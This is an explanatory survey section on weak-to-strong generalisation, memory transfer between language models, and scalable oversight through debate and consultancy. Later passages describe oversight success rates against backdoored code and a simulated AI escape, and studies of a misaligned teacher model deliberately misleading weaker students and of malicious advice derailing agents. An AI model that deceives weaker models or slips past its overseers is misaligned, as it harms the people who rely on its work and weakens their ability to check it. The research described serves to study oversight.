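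## Weak-to-strong generalisation and the opposite direction of help

In most of the systems described so far, a stronger model helps a weaker one. Researchers also study the reverse, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one or writes the memory that the stronger one reads.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI began this line of research in December 2023 with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to learn how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they had a small model supervise a large one as a stand-in.

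They first trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The small model then labelled new examples, and they trained the large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the score it could reach with perfect supervision.

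Performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scored 78%, a one-point change in the student's score would change PGR by 0.5.

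When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. A change to the training method raised this to nearly 80%. The stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

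Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the large model learned much of what the task requires during its earlier training on text. The labels mainly indicate which of its abilities to use.

The kind of mistake the supervisor makes matters as much as the number. Suppose it labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, no simple rule reproduces them, and the easiest pattern for the student to learn is the correct one. If the supervisor instead misreads every sarcastic review, the mistakes form a pattern, and a student that recognises sarcasm can learn to repeat them.

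The change that raised PGR to nearly 80% rewards the student for keeping a confident answer that differs from the label. This works if the student is usually right in such cases, but otherwise it strengthens the student's mistakes.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse the effect of random mistakes mathematically. They use linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The data vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, and training picks up the directions with large variation first. With N examples and an initial learning rate γ₀, the model learns direction k well if the variance λ_k along it satisfies:

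λ_k > 2 · ln N · log₂ N / (γ₀ N)

If γ₀ is 0.1, the threshold is about 0.245 with 10,000 examples and 0.038 with 100,000, so more data lets the model learn finer directions.

The teacher's training leaves random error spread over many directions. A student that learns from the teacher's labels learns the main directions and avoids much of the error in the others. Wu and colleagues divide the student's remaining error into three parts: a mismatch between the two models' features, noise the student still learns from the teacher, and error from the student's training.

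In this account, the student approaches what the teacher would have learned from unlimited data. This explains how a student can beat a noisy teacher, but not how it could use knowledge the teacher could never have represented. Another theoretical result, by Awano and Suzuki, addresses this. According to *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), they showed that in two-layer networks, weak supervision can bring out features the strong model acquired in pretraining. Both results concern much simpler models than GPT-4, so they show that these mechanisms are possible, but not how much each contributes in practice.

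### Transferring only what the weak model learned

A single label gives little information about a long answer. On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback. The student writes its own answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point, and the student learns to match them. But if the teacher is weaker, matching it can lower the student's performance to the teacher's level. Several methods from 2026 avoid this by transferring only the difference between two weak models, usually the same model before and after training.

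Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, combine three frozen models into an artificial teacher:

teacher = softmax( z_student + α (z_after − z_before) )

Each z is a list of logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. z_student comes from the student before training. The other two come from a small model after and before it improved, and α sets how much weight the improvement gets.

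Suppose the student gives token A a logit of 2.0 and token B a logit of 2.5, so it chooses A 38% of the time. Training raised the small model's logit for A by 1.0 and lowered its logit for B by 0.5. With α = 1, the artificial teacher's logits are 3.0 for A and 2.0 for B, so it chooses A 73% of the time. The calculation uses only the changes in the small model's logits, not their absolute values.

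The student in the experiments was Qwen3-8B. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

| Model and source of guidance | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 8B student alone | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model alone, after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| 8B student imitating that 4B model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| 8B student, using the change from reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
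| 8B student, using the difference between 4B and 0.6B models | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 8B student, using the difference between correct and wrong hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The highest mathematics score, 51.8%, came from a student whose teacher was smaller but better at mathematics. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the 4B teacher scored 48.8%, almost three times the 8B student's initial score. The result shows that a large model can, with little compute, acquire and even improve on a skill that a small one has already learned, but not that a model can learn from one that is worse at the task.

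The comparison between the 4B and 0.6B models is a better test of that. Without reinforcement learning, they scored 14.9% and 1.7% on mathematics, both below the student's score, and the method needed no correct answers. The student still gained 6 points, although nearly half of the gain came from one of the four competitions. The method in the last row of the table also uses a weaker model, but it requires a correct solution as a hint. Some of what it transfers seems to be the answer itself, since 16.4% of the tokens that the hints strengthened most belonged to the final answer, compared with 3.8% of all tokens.

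Yu and colleagues' main results don't include an 8B model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so there is no ceiling for calculating performance gap recovered (PGR).

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) introduced a closely related method, Direct-OPD. It turns the weak model's change into a reward for each token a:

reward(a) = log( p_after(a) / p_before(a) )

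The student learns to write tokens that training made more likely in the weak model. A penalty with weight β discourages it from moving too far from its original behaviour. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) points out that developers can avoid running the reinforcement learning themselves by using publicly released versions of a model from before and after training. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) notes that the transfer doesn't require anyone to check the student's answers. Training the weak model did require someone to check its answers.

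Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* that both methods have the same target. At each token, the best solution to Direct-OPD's problem is the artificial teacher in the formula above, with α = 1/β. They therefore apply the formula while the student generates text, without training the student.

The formula needed one correction because it could strongly promote tokens that were very unlikely both before and after the weak model's training. For example, if training raised a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the ratio would be 1,000. The software therefore ignores increases for such tokens. With this rule, a guided 4B student went from doing worse at programming than its 1.7B teacher alone to doing better.

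Guiding a frozen student is slow because three models must run for every token, but it lets developers test possible teachers before any training. Yang and colleagues found that the guided student's scores broadly followed those of students trained with Direct-OPD, except with one early version of the programming teacher. They then trained the student on the guided answers that passed automatic checks. On mixed tasks, this matched or beat the other methods with about one-seventh of the computing time. On mathematics, the guided answers also trained the student better than answers written directly by stronger models, even though fewer of the guided answers passed the checks. This resembles the finding that readers often do best with memories built around their own attempts.

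### Learning from a weaker agent's attempts

A weak model can also supply whole trajectories. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a weak agent on expert demonstrations and had it attempt each task many times. They merged the attempts into a tree, in which attempts share a path until their actions diverge. Where one branch succeeded and another failed, the strong model learned to prefer the action that led to success. In a version that needed less computation, a search algorithm picked the best path through the tree and the strong model imitated it.

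Ye and colleagues report that the strong model sometimes outperformed a copy trained on the expert demonstrations. PGR would be above 1 in those cases if that copy were the ceiling. The strong model could outperform the copy because it had information that the expert demonstrations lacked. The weak agent only had to explore the options, because the task environment scored every attempt. The strong model could learn from those scores which of the weak agent's actions to avoid.

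### A weak partner for a frozen strong model

The weaker model can also help through text while the stronger one stays frozen. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models take turns writing a single chain of reasoning, and the stronger one then gave the answer. They trained only the weaker model, which they call the teacher. During training, they paired it with a frozen copy of its original self and rewarded it when the copy's final answer was correct. The teacher therefore learned to write reasoning that helps a partner, and they could later replace the copy with a stronger model.

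The effect of a weak teacher depended heavily on its training. Qwen3-4B answered 96.9% of 128 mathematics questions correctly alone and 93.0% with an untrained 1.7B partner. With a 1.7B partner trained to solve problems by itself, it scored only 89.8%. With the Allspark teacher, it scored 96.1%, one question fewer than alone. On a set of logic questions, the Allspark teacher raised Qwen3-4B's score from 81.2% to 82.8%, a difference of two questions. So on these tasks, the Allspark training mostly removed the harm that a weak partner would otherwise do.

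The gains were larger on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, scored at best 78.1% alone and 81.6% with help from a trained version of Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion. The same teacher also helped models from other developers. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points at its medium reasoning setting and 5.2 at its highest.

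Some of those gains may arise because the Allspark software prompts the strong model for an answer when the reasoning reaches its length limit. A model working alone has to stop reasoning and answer without a prompt, so it can run out of space first. Prompting the lone model in the same way would show how much the teacher's reasoning contributed.

### How memory guidance differs

Memory guidance gives a weak frozen model knowledge that a stronger model has, whereas weak-to-strong training uses a weak supervisor to try to draw out abilities that the strong model has and the supervisor lacks.

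In the museum example, the small model learned from the stronger model's note that the software could split a party. In the reverse case, a large model might know the booking software well but tend to refuse unusual requests. A small model could label past conversations as good or bad service. It couldn't make the difficult bookings itself, and some of its labels would be wrong, but the large model could still learn from them that the museum wants it to find a solution. The large model would already know how to split a booking.

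An external memory fails when the weaker model can't follow it, however capable the model that wrote it. In weak-to-strong supervision, training fails when the stronger model learns its supervisor's mistakes or lacks the ability that the labels are meant to bring out.

A developer can test a memory on tasks with known answers. Weak-to-strong training, however, is meant for tasks where the supervisor can't reliably tell whether the student is right, so when the student disagrees with a label, the developer may not know whether the student or the label is wrong.

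### Why a share of the gap can mislead

It is tempting to summarise memory guidance with a number like PGR. For Agent Memory Distillation, the equivalent share would be:

share = (reader with memory − reader alone) / (writer alone − reader alone)

On the AppWorld tasks, Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 14.88% alone and 49.40% with a memory written by GPT-5-mini, which scored 50.00% itself. The memory closed 98% of the gap between the two models (34.52 of 35.12 points). With a memory written by GPT-5.5, which scored 91.08%, Qwen3-4B scored 47.02%, closing only 42% of the gap (32.14 of 76.20 points).

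The share fell by 56 points, 53 of them because the ceiling was higher and 3 because Qwen3-4B's score fell by 2.4 points. If its score had stayed at 49.40%, the share with GPT-5.5 would still have been only 45%.

The same calculation for all four writers gives even stranger results.

| Writer | Writer alone | Share closed, Qwen3-4B | Share closed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 34.42 | 76% | 155% |
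| GPT-5-mini | 50.00 | 98% | 107% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.55 | 35% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.08 | 42% | 51% |

Qwen3-8B solved the most tasks with memory written by GPT-5.5 and the fewest with memory written by Qwen3-32B, but by this measure Qwen3-32B is the best writer for it and GPT-5.5 is the worst. A developer choosing a writer should directly compare the reader's scores with each writer's memory.

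The 98% also depends on the overlap between the memory and the test tasks. Excluding each task's own entries lowers the share to 90%. On the held-out tasks, the share would be about 74% if GPT-5-mini also solved half of them.

Even with separate tasks, the share would differ from PGR in both its ceiling and its zero point. PGR's ceiling is the student's own score after training on correct answers, so it estimates what that particular model can do. The share's ceiling is the score of a different and often much larger model, a score the reader may be unable to reach. A PGR of zero means that the student only equals its supervisor, so any positive PGR means that the student has beaten it. A share of zero means that the memory added nothing, and the reader beats its writer only when the share exceeds 100%.

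A closer equivalent would use the reader's score with the best possible memory as the ceiling. Nobody knows that score, but training the same reader on correct solutions would give a rough estimate of what it can do.

### Bank rules written by a weaker model

Memories can also pass from a weaker model to a stronger one. In the clearest test, the banking experiment in *Learning on the Job*, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 read each other's memories. Tablan and colleagues work for The Memory Company and used its product, Spark.

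Over four attempts at each of 97 tasks, Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% and Sonnet's from 24.8% to 31.4%. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's gain runs from 1.8 to 11.9 points. Sonnet therefore benefited from the weaker model's notes even though its starting success rate was almost four times as high.

However, Mistral's notes didn't depend on its own ability to solve the tasks. Whenever it failed one, the software gave it the benchmark's verified sequence of actions and a list of where its own actions differed. Mistral then had to write a rule saying when the verified actions apply, and it chose how to describe the customer's situation. If the rule left out a decisive value, such as the name of a credit card, the software rejected it and listed what was missing.

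Using Mistral's memory, Sonnet succeeded at least once on ten tasks that it had never solved alone and that Mistral had failed in all four attempts while building the memory. Some of these successes may be luck, since Sonnet solved seven of the ten tasks only once in four attempts. It solved the other three two or three times. If the memory did help, Sonnet learned from a correct answer that Mistral had written down but never managed to use.

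Tablan and colleagues also examined tasks that the writing model had solved alone but the reading model never had. There were 49 such tasks with Mistral as the reader and only seven with Sonnet. Mistral succeeded on 31% of its attempts at these tasks and Sonnet on 32%, and Tablan and colleagues suggest that transfer may work equally well in both directions. The comparison is too weak to show this, because Sonnet's interval runs from 5% to 62.5% and four of its nine successes come from a single task.

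Sonnet also did better with its own memory. It averaged 39.7% while building that memory from the same kind of corrections, even though the memory started empty, and reached 49% by the fourth attempt. Mistral reached 24% on its fourth attempt with its own memory, below the 28.9% it averaged with Sonnet's. All these figures come from single runs.

### Habits that transfer between programming tasks

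*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the overlap between memory and test tasks that limits the banking results. It used six programming benchmarks and, when testing on each one, gave the agent only memories from the other five. With three attempts per task, GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of tasks without memory, 56.0% with short general insights, and 53.4% with records of raw commands and outputs.

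This is the reverse of the AppWorld result, where Qwen3-4B needed working code. Code for one app task can often be reused in another, but commands from a machine-learning project rarely apply to a bug in a web framework. The insights mostly describe good working habits, and methods for solving particular kinds of problem accounted for only 5.5% of the improvements. For example, one lesson from short programming problems was to test a fix with a small script. With this lesson in memory, the agent repaired a bug in the web framework Django that it had failed to fix without memory.

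General habits should help any model, including a stronger one. To test this, the researchers swapped memories among GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder on three of the benchmarks. GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% alone, 51.8% with DeepSeek's memories, 52.8% with Qwen3-Coder's and 54.3% with its own. Qwen3-Coder is clearly the weaker model here, with 40.2% alone. Whether DeepSeek is weaker than GPT-5-mini is less clear, because it scored lower on these three benchmarks but higher across all six.

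The gains from the other models' memories are too small to be convincing, and on the benchmark of real software bugs, both memories slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's score. In this experiment, a language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and that judgement determined how the system wrote the lesson, whereas Tablan and colleagues' system had verified solutions. The stronger model benefited much less from this weaker source of information, but the tasks and memories differ in too many other ways to attribute the smaller benefit to the judge.

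### Skills developed by a small model

*WikiSkill* produced both larger gains and larger losses. Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had an agent develop written skills over several rounds. In each round, the agent attempts training tasks with its current skills. A maintainer model then records the patterns behind its successes and failures in a wiki, and a proposer model uses the wiki to create or edit one skill. The software keeps the change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. It records rejected changes in the wiki so the proposer doesn't repeat them.

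Skills developed with the small Qwen-3.5-4B were then given to larger models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, and on spreadsheet tasks.

| Reader | LiveMath, no skills | 4B's skills | Own skills | Spreadsheets, no skills | 4B's skills | Own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 28.2 | 61.0 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 33.9 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
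| Gemma-4-31B | 33.9 | 73.1 | 56.7 | 48.3 | 37.1 | 68.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.0 | 67.5 | 72.6 | 50.5 | 18.1 | 76.6 |

On LiveMath, the 4B model's skills roughly doubled every larger model's score. The 4B model reached only 49.7% with them, so the larger models made better use of them. On questions about long documents, the 4B model's skills lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised the 27B model's from 42.1% to 52.9%, so a model can evidently help to discover a procedure that it can't reliably carry out. Tang and colleagues found that small models often lost track of the search instructions in long documents and went back to reading in their usual way.

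On spreadsheets, the same small model's skills cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. They contained workarounds for the 4B model's difficulties, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing the complete scripts it would otherwise have written. The skills also led it to run many small checks, which could use up its step limit before it finished. Skills written by a weaker model can therefore lower a strong model's performance, as also happens when a strong model writes skills for a weak one.

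These results allow a calculation closer to PGR because they include the strong model's score with skills it developed itself. On LiveMath, the 4B model scored 49.7% with its own skills, Gemini scored 67.5% with the 4B model's skills, and Gemini scored 72.6% with its own. That gives 17.8 / 22.9, or 0.78. But the same calculation gives 0.32 for the 27B model on spreadsheets, even though the 4B model's skills left its score unchanged, because it counts what the strong model could already do as part of the gain. Any such measure for memories therefore has to use the strong model's score without memory as its baseline.

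### Where the correct answers come from

Whether these results count as weak-to-strong supervision depends on who decides what is correct.

| Study | What the weaker model supplies | What determines correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Labels | The weaker model's own answers |
| Yu and colleagues, 4B and 0.6B models | The difference between two weak models | Nothing beyond the models' own predictions |
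| Yu and colleagues, after reinforcement learning | A learned change in behaviour | Checked answers, during the small model's training |
| Liang and colleagues | Reasoning during the task | Checked answers, during the teacher's training |
| Ye and colleagues | Trajectories | Scores from the task environment |
| Tablan and colleagues | Rules | Verified outcomes and solutions |
| Tang and colleagues | Skills | Known answers and validation scores |
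| *Memory Transfer Learning* | General insights | A language model's judgement |

In Burns and colleagues' experiment, nothing else corrects the supervisor's mistakes during training, so the student has to cope with them. In the banking and WikiSkill experiments, something outside the weaker model catches its mistakes. These two experiments show that a weaker model can record or discover knowledge that a stronger one lacks, which is useful to any company that already has a memory from an older or cheaper model. Because they don't show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, "memory transfer from a weaker model" is a more accurate description of them.

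The distinction matters most for the problem that motivated the original experiment. If people can verify answers, they can train the stronger model on them or let it build its own memory, and Sonnet did better with its own memory. Weak supervision is needed when nobody can verify the answers, but then the verified corrections that made Mistral's memory useful wouldn't exist.

A small change to Tablan and colleagues' design would test memory as a form of weak supervision. Mistral would judge the attempts itself, without seeing the outcomes or the verified solutions, and write its rules from those judgements. Sonnet would then work with that memory, with a memory built from verified solutions, and with none. The share of the verified memory's benefit that survives would be:

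(Sonnet with Mistral's judgements − Sonnet alone) / (Sonnet with verified solutions − Sonnet alone)

With the existing scores, the denominator would be 6.6 points. Mistral solves only 6.4% of the tasks by itself, so its judgements might contain enough errors to make the numerator negative.

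## Scalable oversight, where the weaker party judges

If Mistral had to judge Sonnet's attempts at the banking tasks instead of its own, the experiment would test scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The supervisor, usually called the judge, can be a person or a weaker model.

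The problem matters most in training, because developers often reward a model for answers that a judge approves. If the judge approves a wrong answer, the model learns to produce more like it. Many proposed methods therefore use strong models to help the judge.

### One question, three ways to judge it

Suppose the manager of the museum's booking desk has to decide whether the software can move a party of 14. The correct answer is yes, because staff can split the booking. The manager hasn't read the long manual, but a strong model has.

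With assistance, the manager chats with the model and then decides. Nobody has told the model which answer to defend, though it may still be wrong. The manager can ask it whether there is a way around the limit of ten. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

In consultancy, one strong model argues for a single answer and the judge questions it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge. A consultant assigned "no" could accurately quote the manual's rule that a date change can cover at most ten people, and the manager would have no reason to ask about splitting.

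In debate, a second model argues for "yes" and quotes the page on splitting a booking. The manager now only has to see that the limit applies to each part of the booking.

A short formula shows why consultancy is risky. The judge's accuracy is:

accuracy = c · a + (1 − c) · (1 − b)

Here c is the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the correct answer, a is how often the judge accepts a correct answer, and b is how often the judge accepts a wrong one. If c is 0.5, a judge who accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones is right 65% of the time. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and these rates rise to 95% and 80%, accuracy falls to 57.5%. A judge who accepts every answer scores 50%, the same as guessing.

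### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared consultancy and debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The experts, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, could read the story, but the judges couldn't. The experts could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each exchange had three rounds and at most 900 words.

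*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier experiment with questions from the same collection, introduced consultancy as a baseline. It used both people and AI models as experts. The table shows the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly.

| Experiment | Judges | Experts | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | – | 74 | 84 |
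| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | AI | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | AI | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | AI | 48 | 54 | 76 |

In the 2023 experiment, debate helped only when the experts were people. The AI consultants argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges were harder to mislead even without debate.

Khan and colleagues then made the experts more persuasive by generating several arguments and having a model pick the most convincing one. This made the judge less accurate with consultants but more accurate with debaters. In debate, the expert with the correct answer gained more from the selection than its opponent. This supports the assumption behind debate that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood.

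However, these judges could understand the story but had not been given it, so a debater could help just by finding the right passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that in Khan and colleagues' tests, verified quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations and arguments together.

Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, in which the judge sees everything the experts see. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the expert and four models as judges. Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy throughout, but compared less favourably with a judge who gets no help.

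| Judge | Debate against no help, text hidden from the judge | Debate against no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is as strong as the debaters, so its row provides little evidence about weak judges. For the two middle judges, debate helped little or not at all when no text was hidden. When a text was hidden, every judge did best by reading it directly.

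Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. Weak readers fail in much the same way when their memory contains correct advice that they can't apply.

Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes this criticism. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time. The judge was equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong.

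A judge who always agrees with this consultant is right 84% of the time, by the formula above. But such a judge adds nothing, and training on its verdicts would reward every mistake the consultant makes. When the expert faced an opponent, the judge caught many more of the expert's wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

### Where the question stands

Debate has since helped people judge real claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged statements about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

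Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight weakens as the gap between the two sides grows. They treated it as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_guard) / 400))

If the opponent's rating in the game is 400 points higher, the guard wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating in a game can differ from its general rating, which Engels and colleagues took from a public ranking of chatbots. They fitted lines relating the two ratings and estimated how often oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the guard's.

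The estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. They allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time.

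Debate has the highest figure, 51.7%, but a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so at this gap the judge is barely better than chance. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The backdoor estimate extrapolates from the fitted lines. Among the models tested, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest guards. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to find.

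*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. A strong model answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, and another copy of that model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees. Neither copy is assigned a position to defend. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, then decides whether the answer is correct.

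The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts every answer scores 70% on accuracy but only 41% on macro-F1. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
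|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so with only five pairs it is hard to tell whether these two conditions or general ability made the difference. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

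Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap. The useful part of debate therefore seems to be a single independent critique, at least when the judge can check it.

These experiments measure the judges' verdicts but don't test what happens when a developer trains a model on them. Elasky and colleagues also chose tasks with known answers so that they could check the judges. It is still unknown whether a critic would help as much with a research plan or an essay.

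### The memory writer as a consultant

In both scalable oversight and memory guidance, a weaker party reads what a stronger model has written. In oversight it decides whether to accept the work, whereas in memory guidance it usually acts on the advice, and an outside test scores the result.

A single memory writer resembles a consultant without an opponent. It chooses what to include, and the reader may lack the knowledge to notice what is missing. The closest match is open consultancy, because a writer normally records what it judges to be correct. Its mistakes can therefore be as convincing as its good advice.

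*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one assistant's answer is in the same position. It proposes a protocol that accepts an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If three independent checks each passed a false claim 20% of the time, all three would pass it only 0.8% of the time, however persuasively it was written.

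Writing a memory differs from consultancy because the writer isn't assigned a wrong answer to defend, and tests during the build phase can expose lessons that lower the reader's score. Each lesson also applies to many tasks, so its effect can show up in the average score even when a single result proves little.

The reader's actions can expose some mistakes too. If the writer's lesson is to split a party into groups of fifteen, the booking software returns an error when the reader tries it. But if the writer wrongly records that tickets are non-refundable, the reader repeats this to the visitor, who believes it, and the software returns no error. For lessons like this, which the tests don't cover, the writer has the same unchecked influence as a consultant.

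Weak-to-strong training differs from both, because there the weaker model's labels change the stronger one.

| | Memory guidance | Weak-to-strong generalisation | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more | The writer | The student | The model under review |
| Who supplies the signal | The writer supplies lessons, and tests show which ones work | The weaker supervisor, through labels | The weaker judge, through verdicts, often with a strong model's help |
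| Whose behaviour changes | The weaker reader's | The stronger student's | The stronger model's, if developers train it on the verdicts |
| Where the change is stored | In text, code or a graph outside the reader | In the student's weights | In the stronger model's weights, or nowhere if the judge only accepts or rejects an answer |
| Who has the last word | The outside test while building, and the reader in live use | The supervisor's labels during training, and the student afterwards | The judge |

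### When the teacher misleads

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a teacher model explain yes-or-no questions to a weaker student model, such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The teacher gave relevant facts without stating the answer. In the main experiments, the teacher was Flan-T5-XL and the student was the smaller Flan-T5-Large.

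The student scored 58.5% with its own explanations, 63.0% when the teacher explained every question, and 71.3% when the teacher explained only 40% of the questions. The teacher predicted how the student would answer each question with and without its explanation, and chose the questions where the predicted benefit was largest.

Saha and colleagues also report that a misaligned teacher can lower the student's accuracy to random chance by intentionally misleading it. Their tables show that the drop came from which questions the teacher chose to explain, not from false explanations. The next table gives the student's accuracy by the share of questions the teacher explained.

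| Share explained | Random questions | Questions where help should hurt most | Questions where help should help most | The same choice, with deceptive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.4 | 53.0 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| 40% | 61.1 | 51.1 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| 60% | 61.0 | 50.8 | 71.2 | 68.7 |
| 80% | 64.3 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| 100% | 63.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.7 |

The low of 50.8% came from the teacher's ordinary explanations, used where they were likely to do harm. To get deceptive explanations, the researchers gave the teacher false examples to imitate, such as one that placed strawberries high up on a tree. The deceptive explanations lowered the student's accuracy by only 0.2 to 3.2 points compared with honest ones, and it always stayed above the unaided 58.5%.

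That small loss doesn't show that the student resisted deception, because the teacher was a weak model by current standards and many of its supposedly deceptive explanations were still helpful. Saha and colleagues also didn't combine false explanations with the most harmful choice of questions. The larger loss is the more relevant warning for a memory, because retrieval also determines which guidance the reader sees, and a poor choice of entries can do more damage than a modest number of false ones.

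Another experiment tested something close to a memory. LLaMA-65B explained ten questions, and its explanations stayed in LLaMA-7B's prompt while the smaller model answered new questions. LLaMA-7B scored 61.6%, compared with 57.9% when the same kind of prompt had no explanations and 53.9% when it had explanations LLaMA-7B had written itself. The deception tests didn't use stored explanations, so they don't show how long a false one would keep doing harm.

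*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with much stronger models and different tasks, so it isn't a replication. Six agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best listing on an online marketplace, or choose a code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 sent them suggestions at every step.

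Helpful advice raised success by an average of 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%, while malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points. Agents that did well without advice weren't significantly better at resisting bad advice. There were only 24 tasks, and the adviser's advantage came from knowing the best action in each, not from greater ability. Even so, the drop from malicious advice is far larger than the one Saha and colleagues measured with false explanations.

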